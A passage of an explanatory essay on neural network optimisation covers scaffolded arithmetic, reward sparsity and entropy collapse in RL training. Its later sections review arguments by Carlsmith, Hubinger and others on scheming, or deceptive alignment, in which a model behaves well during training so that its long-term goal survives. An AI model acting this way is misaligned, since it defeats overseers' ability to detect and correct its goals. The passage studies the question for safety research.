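A transformer-like model can avoid this if it sees only a small part of the calculation at a time. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) trained a model with 0.8 billion parameters to do arithmetic on a worksheet. At each step, ordinary computer code showed the model three cells of the worksheet. Only 2,446 views are possible, and the model learned the correct response to all of them. Because each step depends only on the current view, the model can multiply numbers of any length exactly, as long as the surrounding code is right.

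The smallest versions of Wei's automaton also show that spare parameters help training. With 81 parameters, three of ten random starts found the correct rule. With 161 parameters, nine did, and with 321, all ten did. The three successes prove that 81 parameters are enough to represent the rule, so the other seven runs failed to find a solution that existed. Student networks trained to copy a teacher network similarly succeed more often when they have an extra unit or two.

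### What the repairs have in common

| Repair | What it changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Written steps, gradually withdrawn | Training examples | From under 1% to 100% |
| Predicting column totals | Loss | From under 1% to 99% |
| Spaces between digits | Representation | From 1% to 89% |
| Grid and cellular automaton | Representation, network and targets | 100% at all tested lengths (binary) |

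These repairs all work without a better optimiser. The network still follows local slopes, but on a changed loss landscape or from a different starting point. Wei also mentions a 2024 case in which Qiu and co-authors raised accuracy on five-digit products from 0% to 99.9% by combining measures such as reversing the digits, adding layers and starting with shorter numbers.

Such repairs would work whether the transformer was stuck in a bad minimum or on a plateau, so their success doesn't identify the cause of the stall. Either way, it shows that gradient descent can train a transformer to multiply, and that the original failure depended on how the task was posed.

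### Proofs that intermediate steps help

Before these experiments, Gülçehre and Bengio (2016) had proposed that intermediate targets are crucial for avoiding bad local minima. Wies, Levine and Shashua cite this proposal in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (2022), but they explain the benefit of such targets with a proof that involves no claim about minima.

Wies and colleagues study a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one symbol at a time. In training, the sequence contains the question, the correct result of every intermediate step and the answer. After training, the network has to produce the steps itself. They prove that a wide enough network learns the whole task in a polynomial number of SGD updates if each intermediate result depends on only a few earlier ones. The error rates of the steps at most add up, so if each of 100 steps goes wrong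 0.01% of the time, the answer is wrong at most 1% of the time.

Any calculation that a computer can do in polynomial time can be broken into steps of this kind. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these calculations can't be learned by any polynomial-time method from questions and answers alone. For those, even an optimiser that never got stuck would still need to be shown the steps.

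In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Kim and Suzuki (2024) show how the intermediate steps change the gradient. Their one-layer transformer computes the parity of many bits by combining them in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. Suppose one intermediate result is the parity of bits 1 and 4. With bits written as +1 and −1, this result equals the product of those two bits in every example, so its correlation with that product is exactly 1. Its correlation with the product of any wrong pair is only around 0.003 over 100,000 examples. The gradient contains these correlations, and Kim and Suzuki prove that a single suitably large gradient step is enough to make the attention weights pick out the right pair for every intermediate result.

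Their transformer is simpler than a real one. A fixed function turns the average of two bits into their parity, so the model only has to learn which positions to combine. In their experiment, the target was the parity of 32 unknown bits out of 64. When the transformer was trained only on final answers, its loss stopped falling almost immediately and its attention weights became nearly uniform. The same transformer solved the task when it was given the correct intermediate results.

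The condition that each step must be small matters in practice. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes small models that learned to write out the partial products of a multiplication but still got 0% of multi-digit products right. For 983 × 43, one model wrote all six partial products correctly, then gave their sum as 43,992 instead of 42,269. In the training format, adding as many as nine numbers was a single step. *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (2023) reported that even a plain network without attention can learn four-digit multiplication when the text spells out every step.

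### How models multiply in 2026

Current language models still have trouble with long products when they don't write out the steps. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, asked five small open models for immediate answers to products of up to three by four digits. The models got between 25% and 61% right, and did worse on problems with more carries. Larger models do better. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most models solve over 90% of three-digit products without writing out any reasoning, but even frontier models fail on five-digit products.

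This limit could come from the architecture and the training data rather than from optimisation. A model that answers without writing out intermediate steps has to compute all the products and carries in a fixed number of layers, and learning to do this would barely improve its predictions of ordinary text.

With room to write out their work, the best models rarely get a product wrong. In *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test last updated in June 2026, each model answered seven multiplication problems five times, with factors of up to nine digits. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right. In October 2026 Mohsenvand gave ten models up to 32,768 tokens per problem, and GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon got every product of 2- to 20-digit numbers right. They made mistakes on some sums of 300 or 1,000 digits, which a calculator would have got right, so they were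 probably working without one.

People knew the steps for multiplication and could write them into the training data. When nobody knows the steps for a task, developers can let a model generate its own and reward it for correct answers, but the model learns nothing from this if no attempt succeeds.

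## Reinforcement learning and behaviour that is never tried

Ordinary training data contain the right output, so a network can learn from it without having produced it. In reinforcement learning, the network gets only a score, called the reward, for what it did itself. Training can stall because the network never does the thing that would earn a reward, and adding parameters does not fix this.

For mathematics and programming tasks, developers usually rely on verifiable rewards. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and a program checks the answer or runs the code. A correct response typically earns 1 and an incorrect one 0, regardless of the reasoning that led to it.

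### The policy gradient

Let π_θ(y|x) be the probability that a model with parameters θ gives the response y to the problem x, and let r(y) be the reward. Training tries to raise the expected reward J, so the loss is −J. The gradient of J is

∇J(θ) = E[ r(y) ∇ log π_θ(y|x) ]

where E is the average over the model's own responses. The term ∇ log π_θ(y|x) is the direction in parameter space that makes y more likely fastest. Nobody can average over all possible responses, so training estimates the gradient from n samples:

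g = (1/n) Σᵢ Aᵢ ∇ log π_θ(yᵢ|x)

The advantage Aᵢ measures how much better response i did than some standard. The sum includes only responses that the model gave, so training cannot reward a good response that the model never tries, or penalise bad behaviour that never occurs during training. The latter matters for the goals a system acquires.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula for the advantage in GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method. The model attempts the same problem several times, and each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, if one of eight attempts succeeds, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The success then has an advantage of about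 +2.65 and each failure about −0.38. If all eight fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average and the group contributes nothing to the model's learning.

After eight failures, the estimated gradient is zero for every parameter, however large the network is. Larger models often do better in practice because they succeed more often to begin with.

A language model gives every possible response some probability, but Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash* that many correct responses are so unlikely that sampling will not find them. If a solution takes 100 words and the model picks each right word half the time, it writes that solution about once in 10³⁰ attempts.

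### Eight attempts per problem

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the share of eight-attempt groups that contain both successes and failures is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

| Success rate | Groups with mixed results | Groups needed per mixed group, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0008% | 125,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.08% | 1,250 |
| 1% | 7.7% | 13 |
| 5% | 34% | 3 |
| 50% | 99% | 1 |
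| 95% | 34% | 3 |

A typical training run is far too short to make a success likely in the top rows. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) made 20 passes through about 7,500 problems, with eight attempts at each problem per pass, or 160 attempts per problem. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, it has about a 1.6% chance of solving it during such a run, unless practice on other problems makes it easier.

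Even the exact gradient would be small when success is rare. If a single parameter sets the success rate p through the logistic function, the slope of the expected reward is p(1 − p), which is about 0.0001 at a success rate of 1 in 10,000. With very small steps, climbing from there to 50% takes about 10,000 units of time, compared with 25 from a success rate of 5%. The expected reward rises all the way, so this is a plateau and not a local optimum. When the gradient is estimated from sampled attempts, the learner gets long stretches of no signal with an occasional success.

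Pretraining on text helps by making sensible attempts likely. A model that picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would hit on a given ten-token answer once in 10⁵⁰ attempts. Partial credit helps in a different way. If a program has to pass ten tests and each attempt earns the share it passes, a group of failures still contains better and worse attempts. (The column totals that helped a transformer to multiply were a similar aid in ordinary training.)

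Developers can also train the model on easier tasks first. Suppose a problem takes four steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time, so it solves the whole problem once in 10,000 attempts. It solves problems with two of these steps once in 100 attempts, which is frequent enough to learn from. If practice on those raises the success rate on each step to 50%, the success rate on the full problem becomes about 6%.

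### From no successes to nearly all

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, tested this on puzzles that no model had seen. They turned Manufactoria, an old computer game about sorting robots, into an invented programming language. In one family of puzzles, a program must accept strips of coloured tape that contain a certain sequence and reject all others. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. (Those 12,800 failures are still compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.02%.)

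Training with a pass/fail reward made no progress. Sun and colleagues then rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed. This reward levelled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test. But when they switched back to the pass/fail reward, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then rose suddenly to nearly 100%. Each step used 768 attempts, so even a success rate of 0.1% would have produced a success to learn from in more than half of the steps.

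The failed run and the successful one used the same network and the same pass/fail reward, so the first did not fail for lack of capacity. A different starting point was enough, just as it was for the transformer that learned multiplication from steps that were gradually removed.

The remedy does not always work. On a harder family of puzzles, partial credit rose a little and levelled off, while the success rate stayed at zero. Easier tasks also have to resemble the hard one to help. Practice on recognising patterns in the tape led to near mastery of the original puzzles, but practice on reading the tape as a binary number, which was about as difficult, did not.

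### New abilities or more reliable ones

Sun and colleagues chose a task on which the model almost never succeeded. Researchers dispute whether reinforcement learning in more ordinary training adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable.

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after training by their pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts, for one attempt and for many. For a single problem that the model solves with probability p on each attempt, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Raising p from 5% to 50% makes a large difference at one attempt but hardly any at 256, where success is nearly certain either way. If p instead falls from 1% to 0.1%, pass@1 hardly changes, but pass@256 drops from 92% to 23%.

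They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Solved at one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Yue and colleagues got similar results with six reinforcement learning algorithms. When given many attempts at the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, a trained model solved 19. The original model solved the same 19 and four more. Yue and colleagues also read the original model's rare correct answers to hard problems. Most of those problems had at least one answer with valid reasoning, so lucky guesses don't explain this result. They concluded that reinforcement learning had made the model better at finding solutions it could already reach. Training on solutions written by a stronger model,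 however, increased the number of problems it could solve at all.

In an optimistic reply, ProRL (2025), Liu and co-authors trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for unusually long, with several measures to keep its attempts varied, and reported new abilities on puzzles that the original model did badly on. Wu and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on ProRL, later tested the ProRL models with up to 16,384 attempts per question. Over 3,404 questions, the second version solved 48 that the original model never solved, and failed on 175 that the original did solve. Chance alone would produce some gains and losses, but in roughly equal numbers.

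The detailed results support both sides. On one graph-colouring task, ProRL's success rate with one attempt was 96%, against 12% for the original model, but both solved every problem within 2,048 attempts. On three other puzzle tasks, ProRL was still ahead at the largest number of attempts tested. On a task about counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28% and the original model 4% with one attempt, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30% and the original model 40%.

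Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problems in two ways, with reinforcement learning and with worked solutions. On the Minerva benchmark, the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 41% with one attempt, against 36% for the model trained on worked solutions. With 256 attempts, the model trained on worked solutions reached 67%, against 55% for the reinforcement learning model. The network evidently had room for the wider range of solutions, so limited capacity does not explain reinforcement learning's lower score at 256 attempts.

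### The 2026 results

Work from 2026 suggests that models gain some abilities while losing others during reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and tracked the problems it had failed in all 256 attempts before training. The model became able to solve some of these early on, but there were more problems that it could no longer solve. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the data, its average score on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7% with one attempt per problem, but fell from 75.2% to 70.6% with 256 attempts.

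When Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, its score at 256 attempts rose above the original model's on both benchmarks. Under GRPO, the model would have learned nothing from these problems, because GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score, which leaves zero when every attempt fails. Chen and colleagues instead scored each failure as −1 without subtracting the average, so training made the sampled errors less likely and everything else more likely. For example, suppose the model gives a particular wrong answer in 90% of attempts and the right answer in 0.01%. If training halves the wrong answer's share and the others grow in proportion, the right answer's share rises to 0.055%. This helps only if the model has a limited number of common errors, since otherwise most of the freed probability goes to other wrong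 answers.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, found a similar trade-off with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They trained copies of the model on easy problems, hard problems or the full set, and gave each 128 attempts per test problem:

| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| Full set | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
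| Easy | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |
| Hard | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |

Training on hard problems mostly avoided the losses, but its gains over the original model were small (a single problem on MATH-500). The clearer evidence is that the trained model could solve a growing share of the problems the original model had never solved as the researchers extended training on hard problems from 512 to 2,048 steps. This share kept rising even while the model's overall score fell because it was forgetting easier problems. Nguyen and colleagues think this reconciles the earlier findings, because forgetting outweighs the gains in mathematics, where the original models were already strong, while there is little to forget on unfamiliar puzzles.

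They also found that reinforcement learning leaves a model close to where it started. They compared each trained model with its linear approximation around the original weights, the same kind of approximation that describes very wide networks. For four models trained by reinforcement learning, the two made almost the same predictions, with an average divergence of 0.04 to 0.13. For two models trained on written solutions, the divergences were 12.7 and 17.9. If reinforcement learning mostly reuses existing features, that could explain why progress on hard problems is slow.

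Researchers have also looked inside the models for new abilities, with mixed results. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a 1-billion-parameter model, OLMo-2-1B, on school arithmetic from step 200 of training to step 2,600. Its score rose from 58.0% to 61.3% with one attempt per problem. With 256 attempts, it rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, a gain of three problems in their sample of 128. Throughout this period, a simple classifier could detect planted arithmetic errors equally well from the model's internal values, which they take as a sign that the reasoning had not changed. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were undetectable early in training and clearly active by the end. These results are compatible, since a model can acquire new features without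 changing how it represents arithmetic errors.

So reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its original abilities, but common training recipes do this much less than single-attempt scores suggest. The largest models in these comparisons had 32 billion parameters, and the results may not hold for frontier models trained for far longer.

### Entropy collapse

The losses at many attempts probably occur because training concentrates on whatever already works. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A in 40% of attempts, solves it by method B in 10%, and fails in the other 50%. Both methods earn the same reward. But if each of the three outcomes has its own adjustable score, as in the last layer of a network, the policy gradient raises A's score four times as fast as B's, because A comes up four times as often. By the time errors have fallen to 1%, A accounts for about 96% of attempts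 and B for 3%. If another problem can be solved only by a method like B, the model may have become worse at it.

Entropy measures this variety:

H = −Σ π(y|x) log π(y|x)

In the example it falls from 0.94 to 0.20. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes entropy collapse as a large drop during training, to a level so low that the model nearly always chooses from a few tokens. It traces the collapse mainly to tokens in responses with positive advantages, as one would expect from the example, and proposes adjusting their weight in the loss.

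Simpler remedies have had limited success. Sampling more randomly during training delays the collapse but does not prevent it, according to work cited in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025). *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that a fixed entropy bonus is not enough either, and *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) instead applies the bonus selectively. Evidence is mixed on penalising the model for moving away from its original predictions. ProRL's recipe includes such a penalty, but when Yue and colleagues added a small one, the score at one attempt stayed about the same and the score at 128 attempts fell considerably.

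Chen and colleagues had more success by changing which problems the model trains on. Their method skips problems that the model already solves regularly and gives less weight to successes. It raised the OlympiadBench score with one attempt from 28.5% to 37.1% and left the score with 256 attempts at 78.5%. GRPO, a standard method, did slightly better with one attempt, at 39.6%, but reduced the score with 256 attempts to 68.7%. Stopping training after five passes instead of 20 also preserved much of the variety.

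Low entropy is only part of the explanation. When Yue and colleagues made a trained model sample more randomly, so that its entropy matched the original model's, it solved slightly more problems but still fewer than the original. Wu and colleagues found that some trained models choose individual tokens less predictably than before training but give less varied final answers, so a model can word its solutions in many ways and still keep giving the same wrong answer.

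### A local optimum or a lack of samples

Reinforcement learning can also get stuck at a true local optimum of the expected reward, which is a local minimum of the loss turned upside down. Suppose a model has a familiar method that works half the time. It tries a new method in a share u of its attempts, and the new method works in a share s of those. The expected reward is

J = us + ½(1 − u)

With enough practice the new method would always work, and J could reach 1. But the slope with respect to u is s − ½, so training makes the new method rarer as long as it works less than half the time. The slope with respect to s is u, so the model improves at the new method more slowly as it uses that method less.

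Suppose gradient steps are very small and adjust u and s directly. If training starts at u = 0.2 and s = 0.2, the model stops using the new method when s has reached only about 0.28. No small change then raises the expected reward above ½. If training starts at u = 0.4 and s = 0.2, the model gets enough practice for s to pass ½, and the expected reward climbs to 1.

The new method succeeds in 4% of all attempts at the first starting point, so this model has plenty of successes to learn from. Even a billion attempts per step would not change the result, because training with the exact gradient ends in the same place. More attempts do help a model that solves a problem once in 10,000 tries and has no competing method.

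Pass/fail training in Sun and colleagues' experiment seems to have failed because the model had almost no successes to learn from. The same reward worked once partial credit had made successes a little more common. It is less clear why training with partial credit levelled off. If a program passes most tests by a shortcut, the model may have to score lower before it can learn to pass them all. That would be a local optimum, but training would also level off on a plateau.

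Losing solutions during training is a different problem, because the original model did sample them. Training made them rarer, and once they are rare enough, they may be sampled too seldom to recover. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) says that rewarding only accuracy may lead to local optima. The example with u and s shows how that could happen, but falling entropy alone does not show that it has happened.

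Resuming a stalled run with many more attempts per problem would help to tell the two apart. Yue and colleagues did something similar when they trained a model with 32 attempts per problem instead of eight. It solved more problems within 128 attempts than the model trained with eight, but fewer than the original model. The result is consistent with a lack of samples, but the run with 32 attempts was also shorter, so the model had less time to lose variety.

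## The dispute over which goals training can reach

Researchers disagree about whether later training will remove an unintended goal that a model picks up early in training. Some think early goals can get locked in. Others think a parameter space with billions of dimensions nearly always contains a path from a worse goal to a better one. Both sides borrow their reasoning from the debate about local minima, but that reasoning applies only where one goal earns more reward than another. In reinforcement learning, the reward depends on what a model does, so models with different goals can earn the same reward by behaving the same way.

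### What scheming requires

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) distinguishes scheming from milder kinds of deception. A model that flatters users because it wants high ratings and nothing more is not a schemer, even if it understands how training works and pretends to have better motives.

Scheming has three requirements in this account. The model needs situational awareness, meaning it understands that it is a model in training and how the training works. It needs a goal that extends beyond the episode, the period over which training pushes it to get results. And it must seek reward now in order to help itself, or other AI systems, gain power later. "Reward" here covers any training score, so a higher reward is the same as a lower loss. Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed, situationally aware model that is somewhat more capable than humans and trained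 by the usual methods.

Much of the dispute is about path dependence, or how much the result of training depends on the order in which the network learned things. Researchers often use the term more loosely, for any sensitivity to the details of training, and this has caused some confusion about the evidence.

### Hubinger's two cases

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2022) argued that scheming, which he calls deceptive alignment, is the default outcome of machine learning. He assumed that training is varied enough that a model can do well only by fully understanding what its developers want. Training was not that varied in one experiment, where a game-playing agent learned to run to the right-hand edge of the screen because the gold coin was always there. Moving the coin around during training would have exposed the mistake.

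Even if training exposes every mistake of this kind, three types of model can still get a perfect score. One has the intended goal built in. Another aims at whatever its developers want and uses its knowledge of the world to find out what that is. The third has some unrelated long-term goal and behaves well so that training doesn't change it. All three behave identically in training, so something other than reward must determine which one training produces.

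With low path dependence, every run ends at essentially the same kind of model, whatever happened early on. Hubinger suggests that training may be able to reach all the solutions with minimal loss because the space has so many dimensions, and that it then ends at the simplest. He thinks this favours schemers, because specifying exactly what developers want could take a lot of information, whereas specifying a goal such as making as many paperclips as possible takes very little. Schemers do need extra computation to work out that they should behave well, but he doubts that this will stop training from producing them, because larger models, which can compute more, generally perform better.

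In a comment on Hubinger's post, Robert Kirk pointed out a weakness in the simplicity argument. To behave well, a schemer also has to represent what the developers want. An aligned model could use that same representation as its goal, so its goal need not be much more complicated than the schemer's. Carlsmith likewise thinks that the schemer's simpler goal saves little information, and that the extra reasoning a schemer has to do probably matters more.

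If training is highly path dependent, goals learned early can persist. Suppose a model values gold coins, but only those in the present episode, and its idea of a gold coin is slightly wrong. It loses some reward whenever its idea differs from the developers'. Each correction to the idea gains less reward than the last, because the remaining mistakes show up in fewer examples. Meanwhile the model learns about the world, including its own training and what the developers want, but its goal gives it no reason to act on this knowledge.

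According to Hubinger, one simple change would fix the problem. If the model came to value gold coins for all time, its best plan would be to do exactly what training rewards, so that it keeps its goal and can collect coins later. Its reward would rise at once to the highest level its knowledge allows. After that, whether the model values coins, stamps or paperclips would make no difference to its reward, so training would no longer push the model toward a different goal.

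In 2022, the evidence on whether training has high or low path dependence was mixed, and Hubinger leaned slightly towards low. As evidence for high path dependence, he cited copies of the language model BERT that generalised very differently after fine-tuning on the same data. Evidence for low path dependence came from Mingard and co-authors, who compared SGD with drawing random initial weights repeatedly until a draw fits the training data. They found that the two methods produce particular solutions with similar probabilities. If that holds generally, training a network step by step makes little difference to which solution it reaches.

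Carlsmith points out that these findings don't conflict. Repeated random draws would also produce different networks, so variation between runs doesn't show that early learning constrained what came later. Language model runs end with close final losses, but this doesn't help settle the question either, since both of Hubinger's cases concern models with equally good scores.

### A local minimum that protects

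Carlsmith's main objection to the gold-coin story is that SGD changes a model in small steps. For SGD to turn a model into a schemer because scheming gets more reward, the reward must keep rising along a continuous path from the original model to the schemer.

Such a path may not exist. Suppose the model values coins up to h episodes ahead, and behaving well to get later coins increases its reward only once h reaches 1,000. Raising h from 1 to 2 brings none of that benefit and may even reduce reward, because the model now puts effort into the next episode that it could have put into this one. Gradient descent would then push h back to 1, even if a model with h = 1,000 would score higher.

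In this example, the short-term goal is a bad local minimum of the loss, at least along this direction, though "bad" is meant only in the technical sense. People who want AI systems to learn as much as possible hope that such minima are rare, but this one would be welcome because it keeps training from producing a schemer.

There may be other barriers too. Carlsmith compares the model to a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family. No tiny change to the strengths of his synapses would make him care mainly about the distant future. If a model's goals are mixed up with its habits, skills and patterns of attention, changing them means changing all of those too, and the model may also need new machinery for long-term planning.

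He still leaves open the possibility that SGD could "find a way" in a high-dimensional space. People have poor intuitions about what small improvements can achieve in such spaces, and many once found it hard to believe that evolution could produce an eye. But evolution also works in a high-dimensional space, and it seems to have great difficulty producing wheels.

Carlsmith also describes a more gradual route, in which a long-term drive might arise by chance alongside many other drives and lead to a little scheming. If the scheming raised the reward, SGD could strengthen the drive step by step. This route does not require a sudden change of goal, but it does not explain why the long-term drive appeared.

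The mathematics of random landscapes can't decide between these possibilities, because it says nothing about whether a particular downhill path ends at a schemer.

### Which goal is nearest

Even if SGD can produce a schemer by small steps, it might reach a different high-scoring model first. Carlsmith, in *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes*, considers a model that has just become situationally aware and whose goal doesn't yet earn the maximum reward. He asks which maximum-reward goal is nearest, meaning easiest for SGD to reach.

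For example, the developers might want the model to collect gold coins, while the model values round gold things in the present episode. It could get a perfect score either by learning to tell coins from other round gold things, or by coming to value round gold things for all time and scheming to obtain them. The first change looks at least as easy as the second, because earlier training has already pushed the model towards the intended goal.

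But there are many possible schemers, and only one of them has to be close. Carlsmith compares this to a house with ten Mexican restaurants and a hundred Chinese ones within ten miles. If all 110 are placed at random, the nearest has a 91% chance of being Chinese. He adds that the argument is weaker if the Chinese restaurants are in the same neighbourhood. If they were all at a single address, the chance would fall to 9%. Goals that lead to scheming may be bunched together, since a model with a short-term goal can reach any of them only by extending its time horizon.

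A model whose goals are mixed up with its habits is probably nearer to an honest solution, because those habits developed to get results within an episode. Carlsmith does not claim to know which consideration is stronger. He thinks SGD's small steps are a fairly strong objection to this route to scheming, but he is not confident enough in that objection to stop worrying.

### Wheaton's case from the order of learning

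David Wheaton argued in 2023 that scheming has less than a 1% chance of emerging by default in the advanced systems that people worry about. He accepts that the order in which a model learns things matters, but thinks the usual order is safe. Pretraining on text teaches a model what it means to follow instructions and respect ethical limits before it has any long-term goals. When later training starts to give the model goals, it already understands the intended one. Any example on which a wrong goal leads to worse behaviour then pushes the model towards the right one. Long-term goals come later, if at all, because each update improves performance only on the current batch of examples.

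He also argues that situational awareness and long-term goals lead to scheming only in combination. If a model has neither, gaining a little of one brings no benefit, so the gradient shouldn't point towards either.

This second argument is weaker than it looks. Let a be the model's situational awareness and b the extent to which its goal is long-term, and suppose scheming adds ab to the reward. At a = b = 0 both slopes are indeed zero, but small positive values of a and b make each other grow. Apart from a constant, the two-parameter network from the first section has the same reward near the origin, and gradient descent almost always escapes that saddle.

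Costs can rescue the argument. If each property also reduces the reward by 0.1 per unit, scheming adds

ab − 0.1(a + b)

and neither property can fall below zero. A model that starts with a and b both at 0.05 then loses both, whereas one that starts with both at 0.15 gains more of both. If a is already 0.5 because awareness is useful for other things, b can grow from nothing. All this assumes that partial awareness and a slightly longer horizon bring partial benefits. If scheming pays only above some threshold, as in the example with h, there is no slope towards it below the threshold.

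It therefore matters whether models become situationally aware for other reasons. Wheaton thought pretraining did little to encourage this, because internet text contains almost no information about the model learning from it. Hubinger expected awareness to become useful once models had to act in the world, though he thought the language models of 2022 lacked it. By 2025, Anthropic was reporting that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said during safety tests that it was probably being tested, so awareness can evidently develop even when it isn't needed for scheming.

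The first part of Wheaton's case is stronger. Carlsmith agrees that before a model becomes situationally aware, developers can correct its goals with examples where a wrong goal gets less reward. But he doubts that they will think of every wrong goal or know when the model becomes aware. He also expects developers to deliberately train models for long tasks, which would make long-term goals less accidental.

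### Goals that earn the same reward

The network in the first section had output k₁x₁ + k₂x₂. Both inputs always equaled the desired output in training, so the loss was zero whenever k₁ + k₂ = 1. The first input could stand for what the user wants and the second for what earns approval.

If the inputs and the desired output are always 1, the slopes with respect to k₁ and k₂ are both k₁ + k₂ − 1, so the two parameters always change by the same amount and the difference between them stays fixed. A run that starts from (0.1, 0.5) ends at (0.3, 0.7), where the model relies mainly on approval, while a run from (0.5, 0.1) ends at (0.7, 0.3), where it relies mainly on what the user wants. The noise in SGD makes no difference, because at zero loss the gradient of every example is zero.

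So the result can depend entirely on where gradient descent starts, even though this network has no bad local minimum. One could move between the two solutions without raising the loss, but gradient descent stays at whichever it reaches because the gradient there is zero.

Examples on which the goals differ create a slope. Suppose that in some examples the first input is 1, the second is 0, and the desired output is 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight on approval eventually shrinks as follows:

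| Share of examples on which the goals differ | Steps needed to halve the weight on approval |
|---|---|
| None | It never shrinks |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 14,000 |
| 1 in 10 | About 140 |

Hubinger expects the gains from correcting a goal to diminish because revealing examples become rare, while Wheaton expects there to be enough of them. If the model becomes capable of scheming after 5,000 steps, one revealing example in ten removes nearly all of the unintended goal by then, but one in a thousand removes only about a fifth of it. Which of them is right depends on the training data, so a general fact about high-dimensional spaces cannot settle the dispute.

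Preferences other than reward can also break a tie. For example, a very small penalty on large weights would slowly move every run to about (½, ½), whatever its starting point. Training would then have low path dependence, but the network would still give approval half the weight, so reaching the same solution every time doesn't guarantee that it is the intended one.

Small details of the data can also determine the outcome. Hubinger describes a network that learns to separate blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another. If the colours are then swapped, it sorts them by colour. TurnTrout replied in a comment on the post that such preferences depend heavily on the data. He wrote that image classifiers often rely on texture because developers train them on small random crops, which cut off the shapes, and that with larger crops they learn to rely on shape.

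Hubinger's account of how a schemer's goal becomes permanent also depends on a flat reward landscape. Once the model is scheming, every suitable long-term goal earns the same reward, so no gradient pushes the model away from the goal it has. But no gradient keeps it there either, and Carlsmith notes that the model might drift from one scheming goal to another, an objection he first heard from Katja Grace. If a model expected this, it would have less reason to scheme for the sake of its present goal. A model that understood its training might also be able to influence how training changes it, in which case its goals would not depend on the gradient alone.

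In 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris argued that models that seek reward, schemers, and models driven by a mixture of narrower motives could all behave in ways that training reinforces. Predicting which of them will emerge therefore requires assumptions about more than reward.

### Counting the possible goals

One such assumption is that training is more likely to produce a kind of goal the more goals of that kind there are. Very many long-term goals could motivate a schemer to do well in training, while an honest model needs a goal that closely matches what training rewards. On this reasoning, training is more likely to produce a schemer than an honest model.

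Nora Belrose and Quentin Pope objected in 2024 that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks fail on new data. Of the functions that fit the training examples, far more fail on new data than succeed. Yet trained networks often generalise well, so training doesn't pick at random from the functions that fit.

Counting the zero-loss settings of the two-input network can badly mislead us about where training ends. The settings form an infinitely long line, and nearly all of them have enormous weights of opposite sign, such as (1,001, −1,000), but a run that starts near zero always ends close to (½, ½).

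This objection shows that counting goals doesn't prove training will produce schemers, but it doesn't show that training avoids them. Someone who knew nothing else about training might still reasonably worry about a large class of bad outcomes. Carlsmith takes the number of scheming goals seriously, but also warns that counting arguments can overlook how strongly training selects among goals. Evidence about what training favours would be worth much more than a count. Good generalisation is only a small part of that evidence, because a schemer can also do well on new data that resembles the training data.

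### Why the argument from dimension cuts both ways

The argument from dimension is relevant when goals earn different rewards. If some direction nearly always lowers the loss, a model will not stay stuck with an unintended goal when a better goal scores higher. But training would also move a model away from a good goal if a schemer scored higher. On this view, training could usually move a model away from the short-term goal that was supposed to act as a protective local minimum.

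Carlsmith describes two ways training could replace a model's early goal. Training might first produce a model with long-term goals, then change it into one that seeks reward only within the episode, because the second model wastes less effort. Or it might first produce the short-term model, then change it into a schemer, because a schemer's goal can be simpler. In both cases, the result depends on which model scores better overall, including any bias toward simplicity or speed.

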